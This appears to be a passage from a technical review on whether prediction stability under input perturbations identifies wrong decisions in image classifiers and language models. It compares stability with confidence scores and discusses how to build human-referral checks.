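A classifier trained on few examples of a class will seldom predict it. In the earlier example with one feature and two classes, with means −1 and +1, the best boundary is at 0 if the classes are equally common. If class B makes up only 2% of the training data, the best boundary for those data moves to 1.95. An average B input, at 1, is then well inside the region for A, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 flips this wrong decision only 3% of the time. If the classes are equally common when the classifier is used, it misses 83% of B inputs.

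The retinal data have a similar imbalance. Of the training scans, 47.2% are normal, 34.4% show abnormal new blood vessels, 10.5% show swelling caused by diabetes and 8.0% show drusen, small deposits under the retina. Each class makes up a quarter of the test set. The frozen ResNet-18 recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong predictions for them were as stable as its other predictions.

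Kalita and Singh also considered whether the gap arose because the frozen networks' features, learned from everyday photographs, did not suit retinal scans. If so, training the whole network on the scans should close the gap.

| Network and training | Accuracy | Label stability | Gap on the test set | Gap with training class frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, frozen | 0.629 | 0.913 | −0.301 | −0.128 |
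| ResNet-18, fine-tuned | 0.742 | 0.877 | −0.156 | −0.021 |
| ResNet-18, from scratch | 0.753 | 0.953 | −0.206 | −0.078 |
| MobileNetV2, frozen | 0.651 | 0.918 | −0.281 | −0.098 |
| MobileNetV2, fine-tuned | 0.739 | 0.813 | −0.123 | +0.002 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by about 0.1, but the gap stayed below −0.10 in all 33 runs. The ResNet-18 was trained from scratch without photographs and still had a gap of −0.206. When it was about as accurate as the frozen network during training, its gap was −0.331, compared with −0.308 for the frozen network. Unsuitable features may contribute to the gap, but they can't fully explain it.

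Fine-tuning narrowed the gap partly by making decisions less stable. MobileNetV2's consistency score fell by 0.070, which accounts for nearly half of the change in its gap.

The last column of the table gives results for validation scans with the same class frequencies as the training data. On these scans, the gap nearly disappears for the fine-tuned networks and shrinks by more than half for the others, which suggests that class frequencies strongly affect its size.

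Correcting for a change in class frequencies doesn't require retraining. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given a scan is proportional to the class's frequency. The correction therefore multiplies each class's probability by its frequency in the test data divided by its frequency in the training data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The factor is 0.25/0.080, or 3.1, for drusen and 0.25/0.472, or 0.53, for normal scans. Suppose a network gives a scan probabilities of 0.60 for normal, 0.25 for drusen, 0.10 for new vessels and 0.05 for swelling. The correction raises drusen to 0.61 and lowers normal to 0.25, so the prediction changes from normal to drusen.

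The correction adds a constant to each class's logit. These constants are the same for the original scan and its perturbed copies, so the correction changes the margins but not the logit displacements.

Over the 33 runs, the correction narrowed the mean gap from −0.264 to −0.162 and raised the share of drusen scans that the networks recognised from 14% to 53%. About 40% of the gap thus came from the mismatch in class frequencies, and Kalita and Singh don't explain what causes the rest. This correction used the true test frequencies, which a user may not know. With frequencies estimated from the unlabelled test scans, the gap narrowed only to −0.224.

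They then produced the same effect on purpose in CIFAR-10, where the frozen ResNet-18 normally has a small gap. They removed most of the bird and cat images from the training data and tested on a balanced set. In the table, recall is the share of bird and cat images that the network recognised.

| Bird and cat training images kept | Overall accuracy | Recall on birds and cats | Label stability on birds and cats | Gap | Gap after correction |
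|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.863 | 77% | 0.87 | −0.060 | −0.060 |
| 10% | 0.821 | 48% | 0.81 | −0.101 | −0.070 |
| 2% | 0.749 | 9% | 0.82 | −0.175 | −0.083 |

With 2% of the images left, the network misclassified 91% of the birds and cats, but its label stability on them was only 0.05 lower than with the full training set. Kalita and Singh changed only the class balance, so this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the retinal results. The correction also removed most of the added gap in this experiment.

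### Features that perturbations leave intact

A classifier may rely on a feature that predicts the class in its dataset but not elsewhere. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple case. One feature, either −0.5 or +0.5, determines the true class. A second feature, either −1 or +1, usually has the same sign as the first in the dataset, because the people who prepared the data left out unusual cases.

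Suppose the signs match 95% of the time in the dataset but only 50.5% of the time elsewhere. A classifier that uses only the second feature is right 95% of the time on test data, and no change smaller than 1 can flip its decisions. Elsewhere its decisions are just as stable, but only 50.5% of them are right.

Tramèr and colleagues found a feature like this in the MNIST digits. The number of pixels brighter than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, predicts the digit 8 fairly well in this dataset, although it presumably has little to do with being an 8. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so changing each by up to 0.4 leaves most of them on the same side of 0.5. The feature therefore stays predictive even under large perturbations.

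### Changes that alter the true class

The same kind of classifier fails when a change does alter the true class. In the two-feature case, moving the first feature from −0.5 to +0.5 changes the true class but not the decision. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues call this excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018).

Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that can run backwards. From each image, the network computes the logits and many other numbers that it doesn't use to choose the class. They combined the logits of one image with the other numbers from a second image and ran the network backwards to produce a new picture. The picture looked like the second image but had exactly the same logits as the first. This worked on MNIST and ImageNet, and a gradient-based search gave similar results for an ordinary ResNet-152.

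Neither confidence nor the logit margin distinguishes such a picture from the first image, although perturbing both images might still reveal a difference. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem partly to cross-entropy, the standard training objective. It rewards a network for predicting the labels, and a few good features may be enough to do that.

Those pictures differ greatly from the originals, but small changes can also alter the true class. Tramèr and colleagues took 100 MNIST digits and, for each, looked for the most similar training digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations. They then made the original more like that digit, changing no pixel by more than 0.4. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits, and at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37 of the 100 altered digits. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by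 hand, and 88% of these got a new label.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that provably keeps the correct label for 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade digits, it matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the original label still applies to the altered digit.

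Training for robustness made this problem worse. When people gave an automatically altered digit a new label, an ordinary network agreed with them 51% of the time, while five robust networks agreed 8% to 27% of the time. Jacobsen (2019) reports the same tendency in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. If the nearest image of another true class is at distance d, a classifier forced to keep the same decision beyond d must misclassify that image. Training on shifted and rotated digits helped, but networks trained to withstand large changes still agreed with people less often than the ordinary network.

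### Inputs far from the training data

A decision can also be stable because the input lies far from anything in the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that when almost any input to a ReLU network is multiplied by ever larger numbers, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100%. ReLUs are units that replace negative values with zero. A network built from them divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one. As the input is scaled up, it eventually stays within a single region, where the gap between the top logit and the others keeps growing.

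The slope of the logits is constant in that region, so the distance to the decision boundary grows with the gap between the logits. The decision becomes more confident and harder to flip, even though the network has learned nothing about such inputs.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have an upper limit. But label stability also detects unfamiliar images poorly. In Kalita and Singh's tests with house numbers and CIFAR-100 objects, the consistency score did worse than confidence, and label stability did worse than both, with AUROCs of 0.684 and 0.725.

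Hein and colleagues reduced the problem by training networks to be unsure about noise images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence* takes another route.

 The method in this 2023 paper adds an extra class to the network, which outweighs all the original classes far from the training data.

### Fragile but correct decisions

A correct decision can also be fragile, because it may lie close to a boundary. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) gives the example of a handwritten digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% probability. If a perturbation lowers this to 49%, the decision flips to 9. The probability has barely changed, and 7 may well have been right. In the two-class example, a decision 0.1 from the boundary has a flip probability of 42% but is right 55% of the time.

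Images that people find ambiguous show the same pattern. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) removed the 2% of CIFAR-10 images with the most uncertain labels. An adversarially trained network's accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3%, and its accuracy under attack from 59.5% to 60.4%. These rounded figures imply that the network classified about 60% of the removed images correctly but withstood the attack on only about 15% of them.

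However, ambiguity explains only a small part of the fragility. Before the removal, attacks made the network's correct decisions wrong on about 30% of all the images, far more than the 2% with the most uncertain labels. This was about a third of the images it had classified correctly.

Milder perturbations also flip correct decisions. JPEG compression flipped 21.7% of the frozen convolutional networks' decisions on CIFAR-10, but only about 14% of their decisions were wrong. Even if every wrong decision flipped, more than a third of the flipped decisions must have been correct.

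A flip may be the right response if the change has altered the true class, and limiting the size of the change doesn't rule this out. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise to the original photograph with the same Euclidean length as that change. A classifier should change its answer for the pineapple but not for the noise. A blur might likewise change the true class of a retinal scan by hiding drusen, because these deposits are small and the scans are only 28 pixels wide. Kalita and Singh's automatic check that perturbations preserve the true class didn't cover these scans.

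Testing a classifier on changes that should alter its decision, as well as changes that shouldn't, avoids giving a good score to one that ignores every change. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) runs both tests on models that score how well a caption fits an image. It measures how much the score moves when the caption is reworded, and how often the original caption scores higher than one with a wrong object, colour or number. A model that gives every caption the same score gets a perfect result on the first measure and zero on the second.

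### What a local robustness guarantee covers

A local robustness guarantee covers only whether the decision stays the same. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines the task as deciding whether every input near a given one gets the same class as that input. The definition doesn't include the true class. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) also calls this property "stability" and checks it with a program called Marabou. For each input, Marabou either proves the property, finds a change that flips the decision, or stops without an answer. The proof can be valid even if the decision is wrong.

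Randomised smoothing has the same limit. Cohen and colleagues describe a quick version that classifies 100 noisy copies of an image and answers only if one class clearly wins. On ImageNet, it was right 65% of the time, gave no answer 12% of the time and was wrong the other 23%, so about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong. They set the chance of an error at 0.1%, but an error here means naming a class other than the smoothed classifier's own choice, which may itself be wrong.

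Researchers can account for correctness by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the decision is both right and guaranteed to stay the same. For one ImageNet classifier, Cohen and colleagues report an accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at a distance of 0.5. Computing certified accuracy requires true labels, so it measures performance on a test set and can't show whether a new decision is right. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) notes that evaluations usually apply the original input's label to all its neighbours, because nobody knows the neighbours' true labels.

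What a guarantee implies about correctness depends on two facts that it doesn't supply:

| | True class is the same throughout the guaranteed distance | True class changes within it |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision is right | All nearby decisions are right | Some nearby decisions are wrong |
| Original decision is wrong | All nearby decisions are wrong | Some nearby decisions may be right |

A guarantee can help check a new decision if an expert has already labelled an image within the guaranteed distance. The classifier must give both images the same class, so if their true class is also the same, the expert's label shows whether the new decision is right.

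## Do flips under rewording show which language-model decisions are unreliable?

A language model's decision is more likely to be wrong if it flips when someone rewords the question. But some wrong answers stay the same under every wording, so rewording doesn't expose them. Where the model's own probabilities are available, they usually identify errors about as well as rewording does, and they require only one run.

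### How to question a model repeatedly

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. It acts as a classifier when it answers a question by choosing from a fixed list of answers. A perturbation can then be a paraphrase of the question, a new order for the answers, or a different format for a table in the input.

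The probability of the answer's token plays the same role as the maximum softmax probability, but many commercial services don't reveal it. One can ask the model to state its confidence as a number instead. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that this number varied with the wording of the request for it, although larger models were steadier. A user who has no probabilities and doesn't trust stated confidence can still repeat the question:

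1. Write several variants of the prompt that keep its meaning.
2. Send each variant separately and record the option the model chooses.
3. Calculate the share of variants that agree with the original decision, or the share that give the most common answer.

Suppose a model answers B to the original prompt, then answers C to six of ten reworded versions, B to three and A to one. Agreement with the original decision is 0.3, which casts doubt on B. The majority share is 0.6, but it measures confidence in C. Using the majority share may therefore mean scoring different decisions from the ones the model originally made.

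In 2023, Portillo Wightman and colleagues proposed scoring answers by their agreement across prompts. *SPUQ* (2024) combined changes to the prompt with changes to the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt changes included rewriting the question or the general instructions and inserting dummy tokens. One version of SPUQ averages the model's stated confidence for each variant instead of counting agreement.

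In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) compared four kinds of rewording: replacing words with synonyms, changing the sentence structure, paraphrasing freely and making the question longer. A second copy of the same model wrote the variants without seeing the answer options. Rewording can still change a question's meaning. For example, one question was about which part of the digestive system first changes food chemically, and the right answer was saliva in the mouth. The longer version added that the change happens "through enzyme secretion", which might steer a model towards the two wrong options that contained the word "enzymes".

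### Wording or chance?

When a decision flips after rewording, the cause may be chance rather than the new wording. At a temperature of 1, a model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The control is to send each prompt again unchanged and count how many decisions change.

*Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) compares how often models change their decisions about table rows when the options are reversed and when the prompt stays the same. GPT-6 Luna changed 13.7% of its decisions when the options were reversed and 13.3% when the prompt stayed the same, so most of its changes can't be attributed to option order. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, a version of the model that returns probabilities instead of text, never changed a decision on an identical request but changed 22.7% when the options were reversed,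 so the order caused those changes.

The more variants one tries, the more flips chance alone will produce. If an identical prompt changes a decision with probability p, and k variants each behave like an independent repeat, the chance of at least one flip is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With six variants of the table, chance could explain flips in up to 57.5% of GPT-6 Luna's decisions. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote the table in six ways, 42.8% of the model's decisions flipped at least once, so those flips are weak evidence that it is sensitive to the table's form. For Kev-27B, another model in the study, p is 0.6% and chance explains flips in at most 3.6% of decisions, but 32.2% flipped.

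Formatting errors can also inflate the number of flips, because Zhang and colleagues count unusable outputs as flips. After a rewrite turned the prompt into a yes/no question, more than half of Llama-3.3-70B's outputs on table rows were unusable, mostly because the model wrote "Yes" or "Yes.", which the program didn't accept. When Zhang and colleagues ignored capitalization and final full stops, the model's flip rate for this rewrite was 13.0%.

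### Rewriting tables

Zhang and colleagues mainly studied typed decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. They tested four of these (Jev, Clef, Kev-27B and GPT-6 Luna Decisions) and three ordinary language models on three tasks. The models classified 3,481 table rows from ten datasets, judged 2,000 claims about tables from the TabFact dataset, and looked for anomalies among 5,059 samples.

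The study used 21 types of rewrite, some of the question and some of the table. In one dataset about blood donors, a row appeared as the array [21.0, 3.0, 750.0, 70.0], with the column names given separately. Some rewrites of the table shuffled or reversed the columns. Others wrote the row as a list, sentences, a Markdown table or JSON. The researchers checked that they could recover the original request from each rewritten one.

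The next table covers row classification. For the decision models, confidence is the returned probability. For the ordinary language models, it is the share of ten random answers to the original prompt that matched the original decision. The last column is the AUROC for predicting flips from low confidence, over rewrites of both the table and the question.

| Model | Flipped by at least one table rewrite | Same, most confident quarter | Changed on an identical request | AUROC for flips |
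|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 33.8% | 0.9% | 4.7% | 0.87 |
| Clef | 31.7% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.85 |
| Kev-27B | 32.2% | 3.1% | 0.6% | 0.85 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 39.6% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.82 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42.8% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31.8% | 2.6% | 1.1% | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35.5% | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.64 |

About a third of the decisions flipped for most models, but among the quarter of decisions that the decision models were most confident in, only 0.1% to 5% flipped across all three tasks, except for GPT-6 Luna Decisions on TabFact, where 15.5% did. The ordinary language models' stated confidence predicted flips less well than their agreement over ten answers. On rows, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.72 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.60 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.50 for Llama-3.3-70B.

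As with images, whether a decision flips depends mostly on the logit margin. Zhang and colleagues predicted the decision models' flip rates from the margin alone, and their predictions closely matched the observed rates.

GPT-6 Luna Decisions did not follow this pattern when the options were reordered. Reversing the options flipped 14% of the row decisions it had made with a probability of at least 0.8, and across the three tasks, 92% to 100% of the flips were to the option that now came first. Reordering had no apparent effect on Clef, but only because its software sorts the options before the model receives them.

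### Are the fragile decisions wrong?

The AUROCs in the table measure how well confidence predicts flips, not errors. Zhang and colleagues also report what share of stable decisions and what share of fragile decisions were right. A decision is "fragile" if at least one rewrite of the table flipped it. The error rates below are calculated from those shares, and each range covers all seven models.

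| Task | Stable decisions that were wrong | Fragile decisions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Row classification | 16–34% | 47–58% |
| TabFact | 5–12% | 28–39% |
| Anomaly detection | 14–37% | 27–50% |

Fragile decisions were wrong more often than stable ones for every model on every task. A flip is therefore evidence that a decision may be wrong, but it is no better at finding errors than the model's own probability. On table rows, treating "stable" and "fragile" as a two-valued score gives an AUROC for finding errors of about 0.59 for Jev, 0.63 for Clef, 0.64 for Kev-27B and 0.67 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions. The models' probabilities reached 0.59, 0.67, 0.70 and 0.74 without extra requests, and they did at least as well as the two-valued score on the other two tasks. Counting how many rewrites flip a decision might do somewhat better than this yes-or-no flag, but the paper doesn't report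 it.

Confidence and flips both miss many errors. Of the quarter of row decisions Jev was most confident in, a third were wrong, though rewriting the table flipped less than 1% of that quarter. Stable errors made up 23% of all its row decisions, and fragile errors made up 18%.

Combining the answers from five table formats improved row classification for six of the seven models, raising Macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every class equal weight, by 2.0 to 6.4 points. Rewriting only the quarter of rows with the lowest confidence kept 79% to 89% of the gain for the decision models that improved. However, most of the improvement came from moving away from the original array format, which was the worst for those six models. The best other format alone did about as well as all five combined, so agreement between formats contributed little.

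### Agreement compared with token probabilities

Yang and colleagues offer a theory of why agreement across rewordings should indicate confidence. Suppose there are two answers, A and B, and the logit of A is higher by g. The model's probability for A is then 1/(1 + e^(−g)). Each rewording adds a random amount ε to the gap, and the model always picks the answer with the higher logit. The share of rewordings that give A is the probability that g + ε is above zero. If ε follows a logistic distribution with mean 0 and scale 1, this share is

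P(g + ε > 0) = 1/(1 + e^(−g))

which is exactly the hidden probability. With g = 2, for instance, about 88 rewordings out of 100 would give A. If the rewordings disturb the gap twice as much, the share falls to 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, just as if one had divided the logits by a temperature of 2.

The theory explains how someone without access to the model's probabilities can estimate them by rewording the input. It also implies that someone who has the probabilities gains nothing from rewording, as under the redundancy condition for images. Ten rewordings give only a rough estimate of a number the model has already computed.

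Yang and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama-2 on three sets of multiple-choice science questions, with ten rewordings per question. In all nine combinations of model and question set, agreement among the answers to the rewordings had a higher AUROC for correctness than the token probabilities, on average 0.79 against 0.71. But the comparison isn't like for like, because the agreement score applied to the majority answer over the rewordings, which was right only 51% of the time on average, compared with 60% for the original prompt. Rewording thus introduced new mistakes, and mistakes on garbled questions may be easy to detect. The paper also reports only the kind of rewording that gave the best results for each combination. On the Brier score, which also reflects the lost accuracy, the token probabilities did better in seven of the nine combinations.

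In a later comparison, a score from a single run did better than sampling several answers. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions. A confidence score based on the first token of the answer had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among several sampled answers and 0.700 for stated confidence. For multiple-choice questions, *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) found in preliminary tests that token probabilities were better calibrated than the alternatives, although calibration is a different property from the ranking that AUROC measures.

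### Rewording or simply asking again?

When a model's probabilities are hidden, one can estimate its reliability by rewording the question, or by sending the same prompt several times and checking how much the answers vary at random. *Methods to Estimate Large Language Model Confidence* (2023), an early test of the second method, used GPT-4 on medical questions. Agreement among repeated answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.71 for the model's stated confidence.

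Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested both methods on 16 models, along with their own method, C3, which places an irrelevant sentence before the question. For example, they put a remark about tourists at an ancient castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They collected 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and C3 measures how little the distribution of answers changes. The table gives the AUROC for correctness, averaged over the models.

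| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Same prompt repeated | Paraphrases | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.542 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.532 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| MMLU (statistics questions) | 0.496 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.528 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
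| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 0.490 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |

Stated confidence was close to chance on every benchmark, much worse than in the GPT-4 test. Agreement across paraphrases was useful on most benchmarks, but slightly worse on all six than agreement across repeats of the same prompt. Wu and colleagues attribute this to paraphrases that change the question's meaning. C3 may have done better because it adds a sentence and leaves the question itself unchanged, though they did not compare it with token probabilities.

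Measuring the effect of wording requires subtracting random variation, but the success of plain repetition shows that this variation is also a sign of doubt and helps to find errors. C3's definition doesn't account for it. A model that split its answers evenly between two options, both with and without the extra sentence, would show no shift and so get a perfect score, even though it was guessing.

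Yang and colleagues also found that neither repeating a prompt nor rewording it as well was consistently better. On the harder of their two ARC question sets, repeating the original prompt with random sampling gave Mistral-7B an AUROC of 0.60, and adding rewording raised it to between 0.82 and 0.86. For the larger Llama-2 model, repetition alone gave 0.75, and adding rewording lowered it to between 0.67 and 0.74.

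Changing a prompt can reveal biases that repeating it can't. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, asked two models 48 graduate-level science questions 50 times each, in the original option order and in two shuffled orders. GPT-4.1 gave an answer with the same content in all three orders for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini for 35%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Fifty identical prompts can't reveal this bias because the options stay in the same positions.

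### The same wrong answer every time

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) describes a case in which reordering the answer options does not expose a model's error. The question asks how to treat a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and may have Lyme disease. The right treatment is amoxicillin, but Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy, in every order they tried. The base model, Llama3-8B, made the same mistake on the original prompt but changed its answer when the order changed, so a stability check would catch only the base model's error.

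How often errors persist across prompts depends on the subject. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common myths, most errors stayed the same when Ganesh and colleagues changed the prompt. On Med-HALT, the medical collection that contains the Lyme question, many more errors appeared under some prompts but not others. Llama2-13B-Chat answered about 35% of the Med-HALT questions correctly, and its accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point between prompts, yet it changed its answer to about 60% of the questions at least once.

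Ganesh and colleagues conclude that common methods for detecting false answers detect consistency rather than correctness. They compared the average scores of four methods on three benchmarks across 16 models. The difference between consistent and inconsistent answers was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 tests, and the difference between right and wrong answers was significant in 6. These results support only the weaker conclusion that the scores follow consistency more closely than correctness. The tests compare only averages, so they don't show how well each score ranks individual answers.

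Ding shows that strong agreement among a model's answers can be a poor sign that they are correct on hard questions. In a graduate course, 53 participants wrote their own prompts and collected 50 answers to each of their assigned questions. On the graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong 52% of the time, and still wrong 48% of the time when at least 80% of its answers agreed. For 28% of the questions, it was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them, although most questions had only two or three participants. Agreement was more useful for GPT-4.1-mini when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Its error rate was then 42% overall and 28% at high agreement.

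A small follow-up with newer models found similar results. Claude Opus 4.7's majority answer was wrong on 42% of 48 questions, and on 36% of the questions with high agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate dropped more, from 37% to 20%.

Asking a different model may not catch a mistake, because models share some of their mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 of the questions wrong, and on 10 of these they chose the same wrong option, about twice as often as chance would predict. Ding notes that the answer key may be wrong for a few questions, so some of the shared mistakes may have been correct answers.

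## How can a fragility check be built into a system that refers doubtful cases?

A designer can build a fragility check by choosing realistic perturbations, scoring each decision by how well it withstands them, and referring the lowest-scoring cases to a person. The check is worth keeping only if those cases contain more errors than the same number of cases with the lowest maximum softmax probability. It usually fails this test on ordinary images, so the designer should plan the comparison from the start.

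### Choosing the perturbations

A perturbation should imitate a change that happens in use, such as a sensor error or a different level of image compression. Staudinger and colleagues based the perturbations for their flight predictions on the published accuracy of weather sensors. In their illustration, the model predicts that a flight will be on time when the wind speed is 22.2 km/h. The sensor may be off by 3.7 km/h, and adding that amount changes the prediction to "too late", so the system refers the case to an expert.

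Staudinger and colleagues based the perturbation for a temperature sensor on its typical error of 0.9°F, which they converted to 1.345% of the reading using a median temperature of 66.9°F. At 30°F, this allows a change of only 0.4°F, less than half the typical error. A fixed change of 0.9°F would have avoided this problem. They also advise testing several values within the sensor's margin of error, which makes sense because a prediction can flip in the middle of a range but not at its ends. Their software lets users exclude impossible values, such as an age under 18 for a loan applicant.

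The next step is to check that the perturbations keep the true class. Ideally, people label a mixture of perturbed and untouched inputs without knowing which are which. The automatic check by Kalita and Singh found no change of class in 360 perturbed images, but it covered only 20 images for each combination of perturbation and dataset. Finding no change in 20 images rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates of change above 14%. Pooling all 360 images lowers that limit to 0.8%, but the lower limit applies to the average rate, and a single perturbation could change the class more often.

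It also helps to count how often each perturbation flips a decision. The table gives the share of decisions flipped for the four frozen convolutional networks.

| Perturbation | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Intel-Scene | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2 degrees | 9.8% | 3.6% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| 10% more brightness | 2.8% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 6.1% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 21.9% |
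| 10% more contrast | 2.5% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| Slight blur | 9.1% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 14.9% |
| JPEG compression | 21.7% | 5.1% | 3.2% | 2.3% |

JPEG compression flipped the most decisions on CIFAR-10, but noise flipped nearly ten times as many as JPEG did on the retinal scans. The size of a pixel change is also a poor predictor of how many decisions it flips. On Intel-Scene, rotation changed the pixels about 20 times as much as noise did but flipped only 2.6 times as many decisions.

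The rotation did not change the retinal scans because they are only 28 pixels wide. Rotating them by 2 degrees moves even the corner pixels by less than half a pixel in each direction, and the software rounds to the nearest pixel, so every pixel stays where it was. A perturbation that changes nothing wastes a run and adds one sixth to every image's label stability, which makes the classifier look more stable than it is.

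A single perturbation is also a weak basis for comparing models. Kalita and Singh ranked their models by average consistency score across all six perturbations, then compared that ranking with rankings based on fewer perturbations. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.44 for one perturbation, 0.68 for three and 0.88 for five. A tau of 0.44 means that the two rankings put 72% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

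### Choosing the strength

For measurements, the strength of the input changes should match the known measurement error. Images usually have no such figure, so developers can try several strengths on labelled data kept out of training and pick the one at which the fragility scores best rank wrong decisions above correct ones.

Strong perturbations are rarely the best choice. They lowered the consistency score's AUROC from 0.903 to 0.755 on the networks trained on CIFAR-10. When Kalita and Singh used held-out data to choose among the five levels, they picked the mildest in 40 of 42 runs. They tried nothing milder, so the best strength may be lower still.

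### Setting the threshold

The system also needs a cut-off score below which it refers a case. If staff can check 10% of cases, the cut-off is the score that 10% of recent inputs fall below. Finding it requires no labels.

If the aim is instead to keep the error rate of accepted decisions below 1%, one needs labelled inputs. Suppose 300 held-out decisions score above a cut-off that was fixed beforehand, and all of them are right. The error rate above the cut-off is then below 1% with 95% confidence, provided that future inputs resemble the held-out ones. Anyone who tries many cut-offs on the same 300 decisions and keeps the best should check its error rate on fresh data.

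Label stability makes it hard to refer a chosen share of cases, because so many cases tie at the highest value. If 15% of decisions flip at least once, the system can use a cut-off to refer those 15%, but it can't use one to refer 20%. Breaking the ties by confidence solves this.

Requiring a model to reach a minimum average consistency score is not a useful safeguard. All 28 combinations of frozen network and dataset averaged above 0.91, so all of them would have passed a minimum of 0.9, including a vision transformer that classified only 57% of the retinal scans correctly.

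### Comparing the check with confidence

To compare fragility with confidence fairly, a researcher can refer the same number of cases by each score and count the errors in each set. The flight study doesn't include this comparison. Its perturbations flagged 7,249 of the random forest's predictions, and about 3,630 of these were wrong. If the 7,249 predictions with the lowest confidence contained more errors than that, the perturbations were unnecessary.

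If the share of cases to refer isn't fixed in advance, one can average the error rate of the accepted cases over all possible shares. For the frozen networks on CIFAR-10, this average was 2.9% with the maximum softmax probability, 4.5% with the consistency score and 7.6% with label stability. On those images, a referral system based on stability would have let through more errors on average than one based on either of the other scores, for the same amount of human work.

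### The cost, and a cheaper scheme

Kalita and Singh measured slowdowns for six perturbations ranging from 7.9 times for VGG-16, a large network, to 15.2 times for MobileNetV2, a small one built for speed. The time beyond the seven runs is probably spent altering the images, which takes a larger share of the total when the network is fast.

One can save much of this by perturbing only the cases that confidence leaves in doubt. Suppose a system receives 1,000 images and staff can check 100 of them:

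1. Run the classifier once on every image and accept the 800 decisions with the highest confidence.
2. Perturb each of the other 200 images six times and average the probability of the predicted class over the original and its copies.
3. Refer the 100 images with the lowest averages and accept the rest.

The scheme takes 2,200 runs instead of 7,000. If the measured slowdowns apply in proportion, it takes 2.4 to 3.8 times as long as a single run per image. It uses the average because, on clean images, averaging found errors better than counting flips did.

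The scheme misses every mistake among the 800 confident decisions. Prediction C in the invented example of six, which was wrong with a confidence of 0.95, would probably be one of these missed mistakes. On ordinary images, perturbing every input and counting flips would catch few of them either, because label stability was practically useless for finding confident mistakes there.

Under noise or attack, the classifier is confident in many wrong answers, so a scheme that skips the fragility check for confident answers can miss many errors. It would accept strongly attacked images without perturbing them, although stability is most useful in those cases.

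Perturbing a random 40 of the 800 confident images takes only 240 more runs. An unusually high number of flips among them would be a reason to perturb all the images. The sample can reveal a widespread problem, but it would probably miss a single attacked image. If the operator already knows that the images are noisy, the operator can blur every image once, which takes only two runs per image.

### A certificate that an input will not flip

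The conformal no-flip certificate, described earlier, is another way to decide which inputs don't need perturbing. To set its threshold, one perturbs n unlabelled calibration inputs, calculates R for each as √2 times its largest logit displacement, and sorts the R values from smallest to largest. For a risk level β, the threshold is the R value in position (n + 1) × (1 − β), with the position rounded up. A new input gets a certificate if its logit margin exceeds this threshold.

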